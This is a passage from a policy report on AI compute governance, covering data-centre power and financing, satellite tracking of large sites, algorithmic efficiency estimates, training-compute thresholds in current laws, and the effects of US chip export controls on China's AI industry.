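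Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The main reason is that electricity is cheap compared with everything else in a data centre. At 2024 prices, a gas plant without carbon capture cost about $0.9 billion per gigawatt, or $1.5 billion with a 70% surplus of generators. The data centre it supplies costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400 MW site six months early brings in roughly $2.2 billion. AI companies can therefore afford to pay far more for power than ordinary customers can.

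The existing grid may also have spare capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University estimate that the US could connect about 100 GW of data centres with no new power plants or lines, but only if they reduce their consumption during the few hours a year when the grid is under most strain. SemiAnalysis is less optimistic about such arrangements and expects most large buyers to prefer on-site power.

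Even developers with plenty of money are limited by the supply of gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of the main suppliers, began 2025 with 46 GW on contract and ended it with 83 GW, and Mitsubishi Power is sold out through 2028, according to Foley & Lardner. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site power will always be quicker than the grid and expects only 15–27 GW of on-site gas at data centres by 2030. The agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the American pipeline of such projects at 47 GW, but only around a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building.

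SemiAnalysis forecasts far more on-site power than the IEA does. It expects on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, because buyers who couldn't get large turbines turned to makers of engines and fuel cells. By September 2026 it was tracking 75 GW of firm orders (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). The IEA's range is probably too low, because its forecast dates from April and orders are much better evidence than announcements. But equipment on order still needs a site, a permit and a supply of gas.

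Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico, planned for OpenAI, had trouble getting air permits and a gas pipeline. The project applied for two separate gas power plants, each just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year above which a plant counts as a major source. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons but still needed a new gas pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, but in June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

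Such delays happen, but they are unusual among well-funded projects. In spring 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the American data centre capacity due that year would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis traced the claim to a count of announced projects, many of which had no financing, equipment or grid agreement. Over the previous six months, their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but they are based on satellite images and local filings for individual sites. Capacity has also grown much faster than Epoch AI projected in 2024. So far, companies have mostly managed to get around the power shortage by spending more, with delays at particular sites.

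### Tracking sites from satellites and permits

Epoch AI finds large data centres through news reports, company statements and permits, then examines them in satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

Cooling is the most useful of these because almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and use the total to estimate the IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware alone. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. The method fails if they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in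 Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Permits provide information that satellites can't. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so their owners need air-quality permits, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Epoch AI can therefore learn about buildings before construction starts.

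Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest operating site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which ranked first in September, is second with about 946 MW. Their order is uncertain. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have between 740 and 1,450 MW.

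The record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but growth may slow. Fairwater, the largest site now under construction, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months from New Carlisle. However, Epoch AI counts only projects that have broken ground, and a fast builder could still start a larger one in time.

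The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 MW, which are hard to find. Other sites are large but inconspicuous. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Many countries also publish fewer permits than the US does. Even a perfect picture of a site wouldn't show who is renting it. The search methods will also have to change as owners leave out backup generators, one of the three features used to identify data centres.

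The 10^26 FLOP training run from the first section shows how much can happen below the tracking threshold. Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including servers, networking and cooling, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. This figure replaces the rougher 2,000 watts used earlier.

29,000 × 1,700 watts ≈ 49 MW

The comparable figure for New Carlisle is roughly 1,240 MW, which is its 1,037 MW of IT power multiplied by about 1.2 to include cooling and other overheads. The run would use 4% of that. If the whole site were full of H100s and did nothing else, it could finish the run in four days.

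At 49 MW, the run would also fit in a data centre about half the minimum size that Epoch AI normally includes in its database. With 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast, it would need only about 25 MW. A company could complete a training run large enough to have triggered the 2023 American reporting rule at a site that is probably missing from the best public tracker. Today's largest runs would be much harder to overlook, unless the developer divided them among many small sites.

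### Paying for it

Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility connections. Jensen Huang has put the total at up to $50 billion, according to The Information.

A single training run costs much less because the hardware can be used for years afterwards. The 29,000 H100s cost about $1 billion. If they last five years, 100 days of use accounts for about $54 million of that, and electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $10 million. The same 100 days on an entire 1 GW site would cost about $1.9 billion if the buildings last 15 years. These sums leave out interest, salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments, which may use as much computing as the training itself. Even so, a company that can rent the capacity needs a small fraction of the money it takes to build the site.

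The industry spends most of its money on building. The IEA reports that five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, and expected this to rise by 75% in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) puts the largest American companies' 2026 spending slightly lower, at $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP, and worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

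Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the funding for Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annual revenue at the time, but lenders provided nearly $50 billion, including $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

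Epoch AI concludes from this that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel with executives of three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. The two may be describing different borrowers, since a firm without backing from a company like Google or Broadcom presumably pays more to borrow.

Epoch AI reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first step in a programme meant to support more than 20 GW of computing for Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers through 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost roughly $760 billion to build. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. At those rates, the build would take about ten years of the two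 companies' combined revenue, before any other expense. Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold in five months, so the plan isn't absurd, but it depends on revenue continuing to grow quickly.

A shortage of money would probably arrive more suddenly than a shortage of power. Waits for transformers and transmission lines delay one site at a time, whereas a loss of confidence would affect every borrower at once, along with suppliers such as Broadcom that have guaranteed their customers' debts. The IEA warns that the pace of construction depends on market sentiment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that growth will continue through the decade, but lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons it might not. Existing data centres would survive a crash, and whoever bought them cheaply could continue training models.

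### What a regulator gains

A government that wanted to supervise the largest AI sites would have plenty of warning. Construction takes one to three and a half years, permit applications often come earlier, and Epoch AI can already name the sites likely to be the largest in 2028. Large sites also tend to be near cities. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the US are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. But a regulator would need its own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately and that Epoch AI's public methodology doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

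The permits also give officials some power over a project, but they exist to protect air quality, land and the grid. An agency that issues permits for nitrogen oxide emissions has no authority to ask what the chips will compute. A developer can also move to another state. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that several leading developers plan sites of 5 GW or more in Texas, where permits for on-site gas power are easier to get.

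Refusals and reviews have mostly changed the date and design of large projects. In New Mexico, Oracle had to change technology and lost perhaps two years, yet Epoch AI's November ranking still lists the campus as the third-largest planned site, with completion in 2028. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and Fairwater now ranks first on the same list. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size and that local moratoria have mostly been imposed in places with little construction. This evidence comes from projects that had already secured money or started construction. Many others are abandoned earlier, and some of those might have become serious projects if permits had been easier to get.

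Delays also give developers a reason to spread training across several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, and its 2024 study found that neither distance nor network connections would be a serious obstacle. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first because they are simpler. A rule that made such campuses very hard to build, without limiting total compute, could push developers towards smaller sites that are harder to track.

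## Measurements of how much AI capability depends on compute

Finding the largest data centres helps a regulator only if dangerous models need them. If a developer can reach the same capability with a tenth or a thousandth of the compute, a rule that covers only large training runs will miss the model. Some researchers compare models of different sizes to see how much extra compute improves capability. Others measure how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen.

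### What extra compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's errors from its size and its training data. The best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, but training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so every improvement requires more compute. The returns also diminish, because each further cut in the loss requires multiplying the compute rather than adding a fixed amount.

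Because loss does not directly measure useful capability, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate the separate effects of compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that scored 30% would rise to about 49%, and one that scored 50% would rise to about 69%.

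Compute mattered most at the frontier, where the paper attributes 80–90% of performance to it. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. According to the regression, that growth alone could account for the whole gain.

The exact percentage is doubtful because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 40 times the level that the largest training runs had probably passed in 2025. GPT-4.5 also looks unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model in their regression, as it would if its compute were overestimated. Compute was still the dominant factor when they excluded every model whose estimate came from that source, so the main result is more reliable than the percentage. That result applies to models that answer without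 extended reasoning. When they added ten reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale.

Away from the frontier, compute predicts capability much less well, explaining only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, the most efficient tenth of models used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to who can build the best current model, but not to who can match the best model of two years ago.

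### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers express improvements in algorithmic efficiency as a yearly factor. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the scaling law above and lets each weight and each token count for more over time. The fit to published results implies that the required compute halved roughly every 8 months, according to MIT CSAIL, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The study covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls that assumption clearly false and cites a critic who argues that the true rate could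 be up to nine times slower.

A newer method gave 6-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described each model's capability as

C = k × log F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at several sizes. The average was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the yearly efficiency gain was

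exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The estimate is 4-fold a year from Llama 2 alone and 20-fold from Llama 3.1 alone. The full range runs from 1-fold, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. For a given score on a composite index of ten benchmarks, the study lists each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through them. The median estimate across scores is a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

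Single models can distort these lines. At one score the method gives a rate of 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, although training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. In reply to a critic, the author dropped Grok 3 and another expensive model, which cut the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200, so even MIRI does not treat 60-fold as the most likely rate.

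The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's study measures how efficiently later developers catch up. These developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, and their models often reason at length before answering, so the models look very efficient when only training compute is counted. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from stronger ones. The 2024 study left out post-training. Developers also increasingly tune their models to the tests, which inflates any estimate that relies on recent benchmarks.

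Experiments give a lower figure. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a 10-fold gain, whereas the 2024 study estimated 22,000-fold for 2012–2023. They traced most of the difference to innovations that work better at larger scale. On Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. They extrapolate a long way, from models with under 30 million weights to runs with some 100,000 times the compute. Their estimate also leaves out better data, which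 Ho suspects is the source of much of the progress.

| Study | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Gains common to all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on a common scale | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
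| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's judgement of the literature, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold |

The annual figure for Mertens and colleagues is converted from a 7.5-fold gain between two periods about 19 months apart. Insiders presumably have better data, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year, but not a more precise estimate.

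### From 10^26 to 10^25

If efficiency improves g-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 9.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

If the compute needed for a capability falls 3-fold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about two years. At 60-fold a year, that drop would take seven months. The 10^26 FLOP run from the first section needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days. After a tenfold fall it would need 2,900 H100s for the same time, and after a thousandfold fall it would need 29, which fit in a few servers. The number of operations a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International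 Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so even at the 3-fold rate the cost of a capability would fall nearly fourfold a year.

The thousandfold column is speculative. Mertens and colleagues observed an almost 8,000-fold fall, but only for a 15% score on one test. Nobody knows how small a model could eventually be and still have the skills of today's best models.

The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how long a ban on dangerous models would hold, because later developers will learn from what earlier ones have released. This favours the higher estimates. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold in a year, a regulator has little time to notice the problem and lower the threshold. Barnett (2026), who supports preserving the option of a global halt, concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well if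 they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and harder to verify. States might hide research programmes just as they hide military sites, but few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed.

Efficiency gains also help the developers with the most compute. If a new method makes everyone three times as efficient, a company with 10^27 FLOP keeps its hundredfold advantage over one with 10^25. If the method works better at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the advantage grows. A compute threshold can therefore still identify the strongest models even as weaker ones become cheaper to train. This helps where safety depends on relative strength, for example if software companies can use the best models to fix security flaws before attackers with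 weaker models find them. It helps little if models become dangerous at a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

### If compute stopped growing

A cap on chips would still leave developers free to improve their methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. In the model, both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research work it gets out of each unit of compute have to rise fast enough. If the share of tasks rises too slowly, the tasks that only humans can do limit progress, and if efficiency rises too slowly, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

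The efficiency condition is a close call. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, equivalent to 2.5-fold, while the research staff of AI companies grows at 0.86. Their ratio is

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

and progress can sustain itself only if the ratio is above 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the ranges behind it span very uncertain evidence. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

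The ratio changes considerably with other estimates from the table above. At 2.1-fold a year it would be 0.86, and progress would slow down. At 10-fold it would be 2.7. The comparison is rough because these estimates are for training, while Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running AI.

The model also leaves out the compute that researchers use for training and experiments, so it may overstate how much progress would continue under a cap. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better methods, since some innovations look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale. Ho thinks this bottleneck makes runaway progress less likely but does not rule it out. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a cap would slow AI both by restricting training runs and by delaying better methods. But the main evidence for this bottleneck is a set of small experiments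 and one historical change of design, and capabilities kept improving in the year before Ho wrote even though training compute grew little.

### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Large developers of models above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size.

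By Epoch AI's count, the number of models above the EU's compute threshold grew from three or four in March 2024, around when the EU adopted it, to more than 30 by June 2025. Far fewer have passed 10^26 FLOP. Any count is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret. For example, it is unclear how much compute GPT-4.5 used.

Strong models can also fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but it was one of only two models in MIRI's main dataset to score above 65 on the index. Although that dataset leaves out many proprietary models and most post-training compute, it suggests that the threshold already misses some models near the frontier.

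People who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to supervise only the few largest models, because the compute of the largest runs has grown about 5-fold a year. If the aim is to catch every model above a certain capability, the threshold has to fall each year as methods improve, by a factor of 2 to 6 based on the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A single threshold cannot serve both aims, and although the Act lets officials change the threshold, it gives no formula for doing so.

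Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejects compute thresholds more broadly. According to *Beyond Training*, she calls them shortsighted because they ignore improvements made while a model is in use and assume a stable link between training compute and capability that the evidence does not support. The findings of Mertens and colleagues give her argument some support. With a 41-fold spread in efficiency, two models from the same company could get the same score even if one took 10^26 FLOP to train and the other 2.4 × 10^24, and only the first would count as a systemic risk in Europe.

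In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and defend thresholds only as a first filter for regulators. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, measuring it is cheap, and a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler think the safeguards a model needs should then depend on tests of what it can do.

Hooker and her critics agree that compute does not measure danger, but they disagree about how much harm a compute threshold does when it misclassifies a model. If a law requires only a safety framework and incident reports, a harmless model above the threshold means some paperwork for its developer, and a capable model below it leaves a gap that other rules might fill. If the law is a ban, one dangerous model below the threshold may be enough to defeat it. The measurements therefore support using compute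 thresholds for transparency rules much more than using them for bans.

### Capability without a large training run

Reasoning at run time is the most general way around a training-compute threshold, because it improves a model's answers without more training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. *Beyond Training* suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise require training with 10^26 FLOP, though this is an illustration, not a measurement. The threshold rules that the paper reviews do not count compute used after training.

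Defenders of compute governance can reply that long reasoning also needs chips. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a great deal of reasoning, only large clusters may be able to supply it, and governments could already be monitoring those clusters. This argument works for uses that need a lot of compute, such as running thousands of AI researchers at once, but not for uses that need little. For example, MIRI cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each.

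Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, can sharply cut the compute needed to train a capable model. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT learned from the larger language model BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation may also help to explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But somebody has to train the large model first, so a rule that kept everyone from building a dangerous model would leave no dangerous model to distil. If a rule only delays some developers, it loses much of its effect as soon as others release a stronger model that the delayed developers can distil. Most published estimates of a distilled model's compute leave out the compute used to train the large model, which makes distilled models look more efficient than they are.

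Small specialised models are a harder problem, because a model can be dangerous in one field without being good at much else. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics test, the efficiency gap between a company's best and worst models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. The same could happen in biology. The US executive order of 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Lower thresholds for risky fields are reasonable in principle but hard to enforce, because 29 H100s could complete a run of that size in 100 days, and such a small cluster would not stand out from ordinary research computing. A rule at this level would depend on developers reporting their own runs, or on controls over the data and the laboratory materials.

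Spreading training over many sites would not change the total compute but would make it harder to detect. The largest companies do this across their own data centres, and smaller groups have begun to do it over the internet. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion weights among participants who did not have to trust one another. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model of that size would need about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold and ten times as many to reach 10^26 FLOP. A project can therefore train a fairly large model over the internet and still use far less compute than a frontier run.

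Barnett lists possible responses, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower cap on their size, and searches for unusual network traffic. Each would bring more owners of ordinary hardware under supervision, but a skilled operator might still avoid detection. Better algorithms would make all these measures less effective, because a hidden network would need fewer chips to reach the same capability. Barnett considers the spread of distributed training difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

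## What US chip export controls have done to China's AI industry

China is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government limits another country's compute. The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, while American developers have bought as many as they could get. The test is messy because Washington kept changing the rules, Chinese companies found ways around them, and Beijing later began to limit imports too.

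### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 BIS barred exports to China of chips at least as capable as the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the aim was to hinder China from developing or running AI models at scale. The rule was based on a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore lowered the data rate and kept selling China chips with roughly the same arithmetic speed, under the names A800 and H800.

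BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with a much stricter limit on arithmetic speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but very fast memory, so it is weak for training models but good for running them to answer users. The table shows roughly what China legally bought from Nvidia in each period, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies partly on Epoch AI's data.

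| Period | Main chips on sale | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

China legally bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents in the year after the first rule and about 150,000 per year after the second. Both figures are higher than before the controls, but China's purchases stayed flat while worldwide sales of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year or faster. The controls therefore seem to have held down China's share of the market. They restricted training more than everyday use, since an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

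In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips, to the export controls. The Trump administration never enforced the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 to China. It later allowed them again, but Beijing refused the imports.

President Trump went much further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. BIS issued a rule allowing this on January 13, 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that BIS would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Total shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Exporters had to identify the users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The chips,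 which TSMC makes in Taiwan, also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make in 2026.

### What actually arrived

For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official said a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company could buy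 up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips in a "70:30" ratio. Officials later indicated they might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

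Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but said that licensed sales of the H200's chip generation had come to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong, which would be worth at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of that stock as sold, or the 600,000 figure, which came from two anonymous sources, is too high.

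Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough to pay much higher prices. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the controls, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, they will add far more to China's supply than the H200s have.

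### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that it would make 1.5 million of them that year, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Nvidia's are also about seven times as fast on average. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's share is

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

and it reaches only 6% at the favourable extreme of Epoch AI's range.

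The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish. To write an answer, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so even a fast processor spends much of its time idle if its memory is slow. High-bandwidth memory solves this, but it is made of stacks of memory chips that are difficult to manufacture. Chinese firms acquired roughly 13 million foreign stacks in the last months of 2024, before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

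The table gives Epoch AI's central estimate of where Huawei gets its memory in 2026. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by their approximate speed.

| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, ordinary (not HBM) | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
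| Foreign HBM, smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, and most of that comes from a stockpile that is running out. The smuggling estimate is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unexplained revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

What could Huawei make with Chinese HBM alone? Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote to HBM: 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei gets 75% of the result at first and 65% later, added a small contribution from a second maker, XMC, and allowed five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. On this basis Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte:

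73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

China is adding memory capacity fast, but Huawei's output from Chinese HBM could still stay near 1% of Nvidia's. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory would shrink to 11-fold, but its newer chips would do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's. Huawei would therefore make around 1 million H100-equivalents that year, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

The 1% figure leaves out chips with ordinary memory, so China could make more than that by itself. Including these chips would raise Huawei's all-Chinese output in 2026 from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to about 2%. These chips are useful for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but slow at generating the reply. Huawei's published plans through 2029 include no further chips of this kind, though a long memory shortage could change that.

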